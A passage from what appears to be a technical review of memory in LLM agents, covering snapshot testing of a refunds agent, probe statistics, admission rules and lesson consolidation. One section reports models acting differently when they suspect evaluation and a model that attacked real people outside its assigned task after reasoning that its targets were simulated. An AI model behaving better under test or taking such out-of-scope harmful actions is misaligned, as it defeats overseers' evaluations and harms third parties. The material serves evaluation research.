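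The shop can avoid most of this trouble by checking rules with code where possible. A few lines can detect whether the agent called the payment tool for an order more than 30 days old. The shop needs a judge only for rules that code can't check, such as not revealing too much about another customer, and a person should review what the judge flags.

The choice of probes also affects the rate. The researchers used two sets. The first contained harmless requests drawn at random, and the second contained only requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run. Rates on this hard set are a poor guide to everyday use unless we know what share of real requests resemble the hard probes. If the agent fails on 40% of the hard probes and one real request in 50 resembles them, those requests add 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If one in five resembles them,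 they add 8 points. Rates on the random set were lower but showed the same upward trend.

Even a random set goes out of date as customers change. To estimate how often the agent breaks the rules now, the shop would have to run a random sample of recent requests against the current snapshot. The hard set is still useful for detecting changes, because they are easier to see where failures are common.

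### How many probes a snapshot needs

If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent probes all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 probes, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A shop that finds no violations in 300 probes can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. At 300 refund requests a day, a 1% rate would mean three bad refunds a day. At the same confidence level, 40 clean probes only rule out rates above about 7%, and 10 clean probes, the number used in the simulation that collapsed at round 60, only rule out rates above 26%.

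Detecting a rise takes more. To tell a rate of p₁ at one snapshot from a rate of p₂ at a later one, each snapshot needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent probes. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

| Rise in the violation rate | Probes per snapshot |
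|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| From 1% to 3% | About 765 |
| From 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| From 10% to 30% | About 60 |

By this standard, 40 probes are enough to detect the largest differences in the office experiments but not to compare one snapshot with the next. The evidence for a gap between OpenClaw and SecLaw with GPT-5.4 is weaker still. With 20 probes, rates of 10% and 30% mean two and six failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

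The formula assumes different probes at each snapshot, but the shop would reuse the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results question by question when the questions are the same, because that removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. In the best case, where every probe that failed at the first snapshot fails again at the second, about 390 probes would be enough to detect the rise from 1% to 3%.

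The number rises again when probes are related. On DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the real margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the benchmark was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. If the shop writes 765 probes by rewording 100 real requests, it has the equivalent of between 100 and 765 independent ones. A single bad episode in memory can also make every probe that retrieves it fail together, so analysts should treat those probes as a group.

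Running each probe several times makes the results steadier, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, running each question four times halves the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. He also advises against making the model's output less random just to get steadier results, since this changes the behaviour under test.

Frequent testing raises the computing bill and also produces false alarms. If a shop compares snapshots every week at a 5% significance level, it should expect the test to falsely signal a rise about once a year, even if nothing has changed. It could confirm each alarm with fresh probes before acting on it.

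### Checking the test itself

Before relying on a result, the shop should find out whether its test can detect anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes checks for models whose weights have changed, and they work just as well for memory. One check is to run the same snapshot twice. Any difference between the runs is noise, which may be large. According to the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a statistics tool, one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.

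The shop could also check its probes by causing some drift on purpose. Kaplan did this by training models on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful. The shop could copy a snapshot, add ten late refunds marked as successes, and run the probes on the copy. If the violation rate doesn't change, a clean result on the real memory store is very weak evidence that the agent hasn't drifted.

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. A shop should therefore report late refunds separately from privacy breaches. Reasoning can also hide drift. When one of the models reasoned before answering, it looked unaffected until more than three quarters of its training material was harmful, but the change showed up steadily once Kaplan switched the reasoning off. Memory may act differently from training,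 but a shop that plans to shorten its agent's reasoning to save money should still run the probes at that setting first.

Simple mistakes can also ruin a comparison. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a test in which the program built a store of harmless memories but, in one arm, never passed it to the agent, so the agent's memory tools had nothing to retrieve. Fixing the fault did not change the result, so the researchers could not have detected it from the result alone. Testers should therefore log what the agent retrieved on every probe. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) adds that an item can reach the model without influencing it. To attribute an action to a memory, testers need a log that shows which parts of the model's input came from the store and what else the model could see at that step.

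These results apply only to the base model tested. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that three models acted correctly on stored amounts that a user had changed over several sessions, while another model quoted the amounts but declined to act because the only evidence for them was the user's own messages. Declining might well be right for a refunds agent. But because models differ in this way, changing the model can change the effect of the same stored memories, so the shop would have to repeat the runs both with and without memory. It would also have to repeat them when a provider updates the model without changing its name. A shop that reuses its old no-memory results to save money should repeat a sample of those runs each time.

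### Probes that leak or grow familiar

If a probe gets into the live store, the agent can retrieve it, perhaps with the correct refusal attached, the next time the shop runs the test. The agent will then do better on the probe than on similar requests from customers. The leak may also affect customers, since Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals make an agent refuse more harmless tasks.

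Testers can keep a probe out of the agent's live memory by running it on a disposable copy of the snapshot and deleting the copy afterwards. This is better than blocking all writes to memory, because some agents take notes in the middle of a task and would behave differently if they couldn't. Traces of the probe may still reach the live agent if a consolidation process reads the session logs, or if the agent leaves a comment in the shop's customer records that a later search brings up. Testers can check for such leaks by putting a unique string in each probe and searching the live system for it, but the search will miss text that a model has rewritten without the string.

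Probes can also lose their value without entering the store, because the people who run the agent get to know them. If engineers keep deleting episodes until the agent passes the probes, they end up with a store that suits those probes. To guard against this, the shop can have someone outside the engineering team hold back part of the set and replace some probes at each test. New probes may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would make results from different tests hard to compare, but the testers can run the new probes against the old snapshots and redraw the whole curve. They need the old base model as well as the old stores to do this, and a provider may have withdrawn the model.

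### Changes between snapshots

If an agent is tested only once a month, a harmful change can go undetected for most of that month. An agent that handles 300 requests a day could repeat a mistake thousands of times before the next snapshot if its behavior changed as abruptly as the simulated agent's did at round 60.

It is better to schedule tests by the number of episodes stored than by date, because a busy week changes the store more than a quiet one. The shop should also take a snapshot before and after any event that changes a large part of the store, such as a consolidation run or a new way of scoring success. When a test finds a rise, the testers can test the store as it stood halfway between the last two snapshots, then keep halving whichever interval contains the change. If there were 200 interactions between the snapshots, eight rounds are enough to find the interaction after which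 the behaviour changed. This works only if the change was abrupt and lasted, and if the shop kept enough copies to rebuild the intermediate stores. Replaying the log may not reproduce those stores if a language model wrote the lessons, because it may write the lessons differently the second time.

More frequent tests still leave gaps, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks every request before the agent answers. It compares the people and details in the request with those in each retrieved item, looks for items from the wrong context, and takes into account the items' age and similarity. If it predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspect items, answer without memory or send the case for verification.

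The monitor caught 97.0% of the memory-induced violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office, but its published scores imply that only about 54% of its alarms were correct in the first setting and 40% in the second. These figures are based on the judge's labels being correct, although the human annotator rejected half of them.

In live use, an even smaller share of alarms would be correct. If 30 of every 100 medical probes led to a violation, the monitor would have caught 29 of them and raised about 25 false alarms among the other 70. At the same error rates, on 1,000 live requests of which ten would go wrong, it would raise about 350 false alarms to catch those ten. Answering a third of all requests without memory might be acceptable to a shop whose base model handles most refunds well, but sending them all to a person would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

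The monitor's signals also don't suit the refunds agent. The monitor was built to detect one patient's records in a reply to another, but an agent that learns from past episodes is nearly always reading about people other than the customer it is serving. The shop would need a different signal, such as the retrieval of an episode in which the agent paid a refund after day 30.

### Agents that suspect a test

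Snapshot tests rely on the agent treating a probe like a real request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would with a customer. Anthropic's audits looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 thought it was being tested and let this shape a choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts showed such signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

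If the agent behaves unusually well whenever it suspects a test, the probes will find no bad behavior with or without memory, and the measured rate will stay near zero however bad the stored memories are. Comparing snapshots helps only if the agent's suspicion stays constant, and a growing memory could raise or lower it. An agent that has seen thousands of real orders may notice that a test order has an unusual order number or a customer with no history. But a probe that arrives among real episodes also looks more like ordinary work than a test run at launch, when the agent had no memories.

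To reduce test awareness, the shop can make its probes realistic by adapting them from real requests, changing the names and having the tools return recorded replies. AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings for this purpose, but AISI still lists test awareness as an important limitation of its results.

Testers can also measure how much the agent suspects it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether models can tell a test from real use and whether they tend to do so. The shop could mix its probes with real past requests and ask the base model which are which. A score no better than guessing is reassuring, while a much higher one means the probes need more work, although a model that can spot a test when asked may not be looking out for one. The agent's written reasoning gives further clues, but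 not every suspicion appears there. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals, which a shop that rents its model over the internet will rarely get.

The shop can get evidence that doesn't depend on a convincing test by having people check a random sample of the refunds the agent made to customers. If the agent breaks the rules more often with customers than on probes drawn from the same kind of requests, either the probes are unrepresentative or the agent is treating them differently from real requests.

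If an agent fails a probe, its belief that the situation was artificial is not a reason to dismiss the result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during a security evaluation. In their reconstructions, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

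## Deciding which episodes to store

Snapshot tests can show that a memory store has gone bad, but only after the agent has used it for a while. The shop could have acted earlier, when the lamp refund first came up for storage. An admission rule is the test an episode must pass before it enters the store. Many agents barely have one, and *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this part of their design "poorly specified and weakly controlled".

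### Four admission rules compared

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what difference the rule makes. They used three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each task, the health-records agent retrieved four past episodes, the driving agent one and the intrusion agent three. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four rules:

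- **Fixed memory.** The agent keeps its starting examples and adds nothing.
- **Store everything.** Every episode goes in, right or wrong.
- **Model as judge.** A language model decides whether the episode was good enough.
- **Check against ground truth.** An episode goes in only if its output agrees with the known answer. The paper calls this human evaluation, but the researchers simulated the human with the answer key.

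The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of stored episodes in brackets.

| Admission rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Model as judge | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Check against ground truth | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

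On health records and driving, storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and the ground-truth check was clearly the best rule. The intrusion results are weak evidence for or against these findings, because gaps of up to about four points can arise by chance with 1,200 tasks.

Even a crude filter helps if the agent fails most of the time. On health records, the model judge was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, yet it more than doubled the success rate. With this filter, the agent got about 750 tasks right and stored about 1,780 new episodes, so at least 58% of the new episodes were wrong, compared with 87% when it stored everything.

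On the driving task, the agent did worse when the model judge chose which episodes to store than when no episodes were added. The judge's instructions were to check whether the planned path generally headed towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions. The success test was stricter and required the path to stay close to the one a real car had taken. At least 24% of the paths that the judge admitted failed that test. The starting examples were all recordings of real driving, so each bad path lowered the quality of the store. An agent that retrieves only one episode also has no other episode to compare with a bad one.

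### How one error becomes many

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to a tendency they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. For the health-records agent, they measured the similarity between outputs with software that detects plagiarised code. As the store grew, the agent found closer matches for each task, and its outputs became more similar to the stored ones.

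The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers plotted running averages, and two averages that both rise during a run will correlate whatever the cause. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, so even an agent that copied nothing would show some correlation.

A second experiment, on the driving agent, is more convincing. The researchers let the agent retrieve the same episodes as before but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored paths had been harming it. With the store-everything rule and the model judge, the gap between the two versions widened during the run because of error propagation, in which the agent copies a mistake, stores the result, and later copies that result. With the ground-truth check, the gap closed, and by the end of the run the agent did slightly better with its own stored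 paths than with the correct ones. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations, where errors lasted for several turns and spread mainly through what the system wrote to memory.

In the shop, each late refund modelled on the lamp refund adds another episode that supports the exception. By the tenth such request, every episode the agent retrieves may be a late refund.

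### A simple model of the feedback loop

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how much the judge matters. Suppose the agent retrieves one stored episode at random for each task. It succeeds 80% of the time if that episode is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. If w is the share of wrong episodes in the store, the agent's success rate is

S = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w.

If the agent stores everything, a share 1 − S of the new episodes is wrong. The store settles when new episodes are wrong as often as old ones:

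w = 1 − S = 0.2 + 0.4w, so w = 1/3 and S ≈ 67%.

Now add a judge that admits a share g of the good episodes and a share b of the bad ones. The store settles when

w = b(1 − S) / [gS + b(1 − S)].

With g = 0.95 and b = 0.30, substituting for S gives 0.26w² − 0.70w + 0.06 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is w ≈ 0.09, which gives a success rate of about 76%. The table also includes two other judges.

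| Judge | Good episodes admitted | Bad episodes admitted | Share of store wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (store everything) | 100% | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Fairly accurate | 95% | 30% | 9% | 76% |
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 5% | 78% |
| Biased towards errors | 50% | 100% | 62% | 55% |

The strict judge discards half of the good episodes and still gives the better result, because the result depends only on the ratio of b to g. In practice, however, a very strict judge may leave the store without any example of a rare kind of request.

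The biased judge is worse than no judge. It resembles a customer asking for a late refund, who is happy with every improper refund and resents many proper refusals. This might not show in the shop's overall figures, because a memory store in which only 9% of episodes are wrong may still be almost entirely wrong about late parcels. Real agents retrieve similar episodes, not random ones, so an agent handling a late parcel could be relying mostly on wrong episodes.

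Whether memory helps depends on how well the agent performs without it. If the base model succeeded 70% of the time without memory, an agent that stored every episode would succeed more often with its memory switched off. Under these assumptions, memory would help only if fewer than a quarter of the stored episodes were wrong.

### Results with newer models

Xiong and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They repeated the driving task with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and storing only the episodes that passed a ground-truth check again worked better than keeping the memory fixed. They didn't repeat the tests of the store-everything rule or the model judge, so the results don't show whether an unfiltered store also harms the performance of larger models.

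Later work suggests that storing everything is not always harmful. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three newer open models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Storing every episode with its outcome beat having no memory in all nine combinations of model and task, and average success rose from about 41% to 53.5%. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Xiong and colleagues compared storing everything with a fixed set of mostly correct examples, which is a harder standard than no memory. The outcome labels may also matter, because without them a failed episode looks like an example to follow rather than a warning. Nobody seems to have directly compared storing episodes with and without these labels.

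Filtering still helps newer models. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on household tasks in a text simulation. The model solved 61.2% of them without memory, 73.4% when it stored every candidate memory and 96.3% when it stored only candidates that passed a test. The filtered store was also 41% smaller.

Their test is unusual because it measures a memory's effect on the agent before storing it. After each task, the model chooses up to five decisive steps, writes a short hint about each and labels the step good or bad. The system then replays each decision with and without the hint and compares the probabilities of the possible actions. It stores the hint only if those probabilities change enough and in the right direction, towards a step labelled good or away from one labelled bad. Checking only the size of the change barely helped, raising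 success to just 74.9%. Checking the direction as well added another 21 points.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer, and a list of possible actions. It also depends on the labels being correct. If the model labelled the decision to refund the lamp as good, a hint to make exceptions for late parcels would push the agent in the "right" direction and pass. The replay can show that a memory will affect the agent, but somebody still has to decide whether the effect is wanted.

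Wang and colleagues tried a simpler filter for an agent that stored rules drawn from its episodes. They had GPT-5.5 assess each rule before the agent stored it, and success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. They give no margin of error for this comparison.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one to look for the cause. In 70 cases (20%), the agent had followed an incorrect memory. In another 114, the memory was correct, but the agent applied it in the wrong place, misused it or overlooked a better one. The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory. If these labels are right, a filter that removed every incorrect memory would have prevented at most a fifth of the failures.

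### Who gives the verdict

Having the agent judge its own episode takes the fewest resources, and the verdict is available as soon as the agent stops. But that verdict mostly reflects whether the agent finished, and the refunds agent finished the lamp request without trouble. The health-records result suggests that this signal is useful for discarding runs that broke down, but it isn't enough for deciding what the agent should imitate.

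A second language model can do better if it applies the standard the shop cares about. The driving judge accepted paths that were sensible in general but wrong by the test's standard. A judge that scores the refunds agent on helpfulness and politeness would make the same kind of mistake. The shop could instead give the judge the refund policy and the order record, and use ordinary code to check dates and amounts. It should also measure the judge's g and b on a few hundred episodes that people have already checked. Overall accuracy can mislead, because if 90% of episodes are good, a judge that admits everything is 90% accurate.

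Some results, such as the finance department's verdict or a customer's payment dispute, arrive long after the conversation. The shop could hold new episodes in a queue that the agent can't search until the result arrives. This slows the agent's learning, which matters most in its first months, so the shop might release episodes about routine refunds after an automatic check and hold back only the exceptions. Some results never arrive, a problem older case-based systems also had.

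People are the obvious judges for difficult cases, but they are slow. At two minutes per episode, checking all 300 of the shop's daily requests would take ten hours. Someone could instead review 30 episodes a day and store only those that pass, which would still add several hundred a month. The strict judge in the illustrative model shows why this may be worthwhile, as long as the reviewer picks unusual requests as well as common ones. The ground-truth figures from Xiong and colleagues give a rough upper limit on what such a reviewer could achieve, since real reviewers get tired and disagree.

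### Successes that are not safe to copy

Even a perfectly accurate verdict on success can let unsafe episodes into memory. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule as storing a strategy whenever its task reward exceeds a threshold. Ordinary tasks can have what the paper calls "high-utility but low-trust shortcut strategies", which its formal model labels toxic. The rule will keep these strategies because it tests only for success.

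To test this, the researchers let agents learn from harmless problems in mathematics, science, coding and tool use. The only feedback was whether each answer was correct, and it was always accurate. They then froze the memory and tested the agents on safety, truthfulness, privacy and similar qualities. With the ReasoningBank memory system, GPT-5.2's compliance on the tool-use tests fell from 75.8% to 58.1%. Qwen3-32B's compliance on the coding tests fell from 46.2% to 39.5%.

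GPT-5.2 with Memento's memory was an exception to the decline. It improved on the science tests and on the tool-use tests, where it rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Cheng and colleagues write that in the extreme case a store could fill entirely with toxic shortcuts, but they measured nothing close to that. Their results do show that accurate feedback on success does not guarantee safety.

The shop's admission rule therefore needs to check separately that the agent completed the task and that it broke no rule in doing so. With a combined score, customer satisfaction could outweigh a breach of policy. The shop can reuse the rule checks from its snapshot tests for the second condition.

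The rule also has to count a proper refusal as a success. Otherwise the store will contain hardly any refusals, which is why harmless experience made the agents less safe in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

The system could store a risky memory with a warning instead of rejecting it. TAME attaches a note about possible risks to each memory, but the notes made little difference. In the science tests with GPT-5.2, compliance was 80.9% with the notes and 80.2% without them after the first set of problems, and 80.7% either way after the second. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) tested a similar choice on stored user preferences. An agent received annotated memories and was instructed to acknowledge them but not adopt them, yet it let them intrude on unrelated subjects in 42.5% of cases. Admitting memories more strictly, with the presentation unchanged, cut that by a further 17.5 percentage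 points. When an episode contains a known breach, leaving it out looks safer than storing it with a warning.

The lamp episode might still be useful as an example of what not to do. Lee and colleagues built memories from successful runs, failed runs or both, on two sets of tasks. Lessons from failures alone led to better scores than lessons from successes alone, and using both was best. But when the agent saw only the lessons and not the runs behind them, lessons from failures also made it fail more often on tasks it could already do, at a rate of just over 9% on each set. Lee and colleagues measured failed tasks, not broken rules, so the finding may not apply to the lamp episode. A cautious shop would keep the episode in an archive that investigators can read but the agent cannot search.

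An admission check looks at episodes one at a time, so it can miss harm from episodes that are individually harmless, and adding a second condition does not fix this. The coding agent that stopped refusing requests for malware had read only harmless bug-fixing strategies.

### Checking a memory against its history

An agent may also store a false record of an episode. Suppose a model summarises the lamp conversation as "refund approved because the carrier admitted the delay", when the customer only said that the parcel was late. Scoring the summary's usefulness won't catch this error because, as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *ConsistencyGate*, a false detail is just as relevant, new and recent as the true one.

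Their remedy is to ask a language model five times how well the source supports the proposed memory, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to store it only if the average is at least 0.7. They tested this on real conversations in which half of the proposed facts contained a planted error. On one set, the share of errors among the stored facts fell from 50% to 34.1%, but the check kept only 58% of the correct facts. On another, the share of errors fell to 36.7%, and the check kept 93% of the correct facts. The test also made errors easier to catch, because the correct facts were already in memory for comparison.

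Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that two systems had written from long conversations, with no planted errors. Their method, DerivAudit, checks whether each memory follows from what the agent had seen when it wrote it. In one example, a woman hopes to found a sports academy and has supportive friends. The stored memory combines these two details into the unsupported claim that she is actively building the academy with her friends' support.

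Many memories looked unsupported only because the system had cited too little. The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. When Liu and Zhao added relevant passages from earlier in the conversation, about 60% of those memories turned out to be supported. Around a fifth of all the memories remained unsupported.

They then asked three open models to decide which of the 391 memories with a settled label to admit. The models admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. Showing the models more of the history helped them keep valid memories but also made two of the three more likely to admit unsupported ones. If a judge of episodes were this lenient, the agent in the illustrative model would settle at a success rate of 68% to 72%, compared with 67% if it stored everything.

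Asking a model to verify more details before storing a memory can make it reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and asked the models to verify four extra details, all of them true. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. A team that keeps adding questions to its checklist could end up with an almost empty store without knowing why.

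The labels came mainly from language models, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. The memories were also facts about people, not records of completed tasks. A refunds agent's tools log the order date, the amount and the payment directly, so if the shop stores those entries unchanged, only the model's account of why it acted needs this kind of check.

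## Keeping raw episodes or rewriting them as lessons

Once an episode passes the admission rule, the shop can store it as it happened or have a model turn it into a lesson. At 300 refunds a day, the agent would collect more than 100,000 episodes in a year. It reads only a few per task, so the more episodes it stores, the more it depends on search to find the right ones. A lesson such as "refund gift-card purchases as store credit" can replace hundreds of episodes and may apply to purchases unlike any the agent has seen.

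Rewriting episodes as lessons loses evidence. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of ways to compress what a model reads, warns that merging memories can lose details, the order of events and conditions that later tasks need. Ding and colleagues add that names, dates and identifiers can also be lost, and that a later search may not find the memory without them. If the gift-card lesson is the shop's only record, nobody can check whether it came from two hundred refunds or from one.

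Most systems also update their lessons after each new episode or batch. A model reads the current lessons along with the new material and writes an updated set, so a mistake in one version becomes part of the input to the next.

### Nineteen puzzles

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated consolidation under favourable conditions. They used puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle combined one of six ways of selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring.

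The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 with those lessons in its context.

Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but in the introduction that it failed on 46%. The count supports the introduction, because nine failures out of 19 is 47%. The 54% is roughly the share that the model still solved.

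The starting score of 100% also makes the fall look larger than it was. A model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, so if puzzles are chosen because the model solved them, its score will tend to be lower on any repeat. In the original run, the model solved 18 of the 19 puzzles when its lessons were written in a single pass over all of them. Over ten repeats, that method averaged 70.0%, while updating after every puzzle averaged 55.8%. Repeated updating therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, rather than the 42 seen in the original run.

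A larger test used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least five of ten runs without memory. The model's average score fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds.

After one round, the average had dropped only slightly, to 55.1%, but the model now failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs. Bad luck can't explain this, since a model that solves a puzzle half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing it ten times in a row. For the average to be 55.1%, the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. The lessons had made the model much better at some puzzles and unable to solve others, but anyone who tracked only the average would have seen just a small drop.

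The same rise and fall appeared on other tasks. In a simulated online shop called WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini had a success rate of 0.64 with lessons drawn from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. When it read the examples themselves, its success rate held up as their number grew. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a different memory method, independently reports that the methods it was compared with improved at first and then did worse than having no memory.

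Longer prompts do not explain the decline. When Zhang and colleagues padded the puzzle prompts to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Models that managed their own memory

To test whether stronger models with more freedom would avoid the problem, the researchers ran four models from 2026 inside a general-purpose coding agent, where the models could freely inspect, revise and delete their memories. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

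| Base model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps | Fall from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 10 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 22 points |

Every model reached its best score by step 128 and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its no-memory score. Some of the decline is probably an artefact, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. GPT-5.5's rise from 78% to 80%, for example, is a difference of one puzzle. The falls of 22 points, or 11 puzzles, are harder to attribute to chance, especially since all four models declined.

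### How good episodes become bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to three mistakes. One is merging episodes that don't belong together. When GPT-5.4 could choose what to keep, it took 71 steps and 568 examples before its store covered all six kinds of puzzle. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often combined different kinds. In one run, it reduced the 19 puzzles to a single lesson about objects inside a frame. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle whose only rule was to erase every object of one colour. It solved all ten test grids without the lesson, but when given the lesson, it looked for a frame and failed on all ten.

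The refunds agent could do the same with the kettle and the lamp. In both episodes, something blocked an ordinary refund and the agent found a way to satisfy the customer. A model might merge them into "when the standard refund is blocked, find an alternative". That advice is good when the obstacle is a gift card but bad when it is the 30-day policy.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In simulated household tasks, lessons about moving an object from one place to another misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. Over a series of 15 science tasks, a store that carried its lessons from task to task collected about five times as many overgeneralised entries as stores that started afresh for each task, according to a language model that labelled them. Liu and Zhao found that as a model repeatedly extracted and rewrote memories of conversations,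 dates shifted more often and plans were increasingly recorded as facts. On questions that depended on a particular memory, a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with the correct one, almost as much as removing the memory.

The third mistake happens when the episodes are too similar. After many rounds on puzzles of one kind, the model still did well on those exact puzzles but failed simple variations. If the shop consolidated its memory in the first week of January, it might get rules that fit only refunds for Christmas presents but are worded as rules for all refunds.

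To see which part of the updating process causes the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same examples in the same order but restricted what it could do at each update. The table shows its accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and reword lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
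| Nothing: it kept the episodes and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory at all, accuracy was 38.6%. Preventing the model from rewording lessons, while still letting it add and delete them, raised accuracy by about 21 points, so rewording existing lessons is probably the most harmful step. The three restricted versions have no margins of error, so smaller gaps, such as the one between the first two rows, may be due to chance. Hiding the earlier lessons worked well but isn't practical, because the model then can't avoid writing duplicates. In a version with larger batches, the store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually no longer fit in the model's context.

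Fewer, larger updates also helped, though keeping the episodes still worked better. When the model could reword freely, its accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% if it consolidated 32 examples at a time and 43.2% if it consolidated one at a time.

### When a deleted error comes back

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Suppose the refunds agent has the lesson "make an exception when the parcel came late" and, following it, refunds a customer on day 40. An engineer then deletes the lesson. The day-40 episode is still in the store, and at the next consolidation a model may read it and write the same lesson again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from the error propagation described in the previous section, where an agent copies a stored mistake directly. (A later section deals with finding and repairing everything that a bad memory has influenced.)

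Their remedy, which they call anti-persistence, is to store episodes and outcomes but never lessons. When a task arrives, the agent can read similar episodes unedited or have the model write guidance for that one task. The guidance may describe actions that worked, set out an overall plan, or list mistakes to avoid. After the task, the system stores the new episode and discards the guidance.

The agent chooses among these four options by how well each has worked on similar tasks. It looks up as many as ten of them and gives each option the score

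r + 0.5 √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of similar tasks found, n is how many of them used the option, and r is the option's average reward on those tasks. Closer and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if writing guidance took an extra model call. The second term gives a bonus to options that the agent has rarely tried. An option with an average reward of 0.65 that two of ten similar tasks had used would score 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. One with an average of 0.10 that four of them had used would score 0.48.

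Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others on new tasks after ten rounds of learning. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs.

| Base model | Tasks | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Lessons discarded after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
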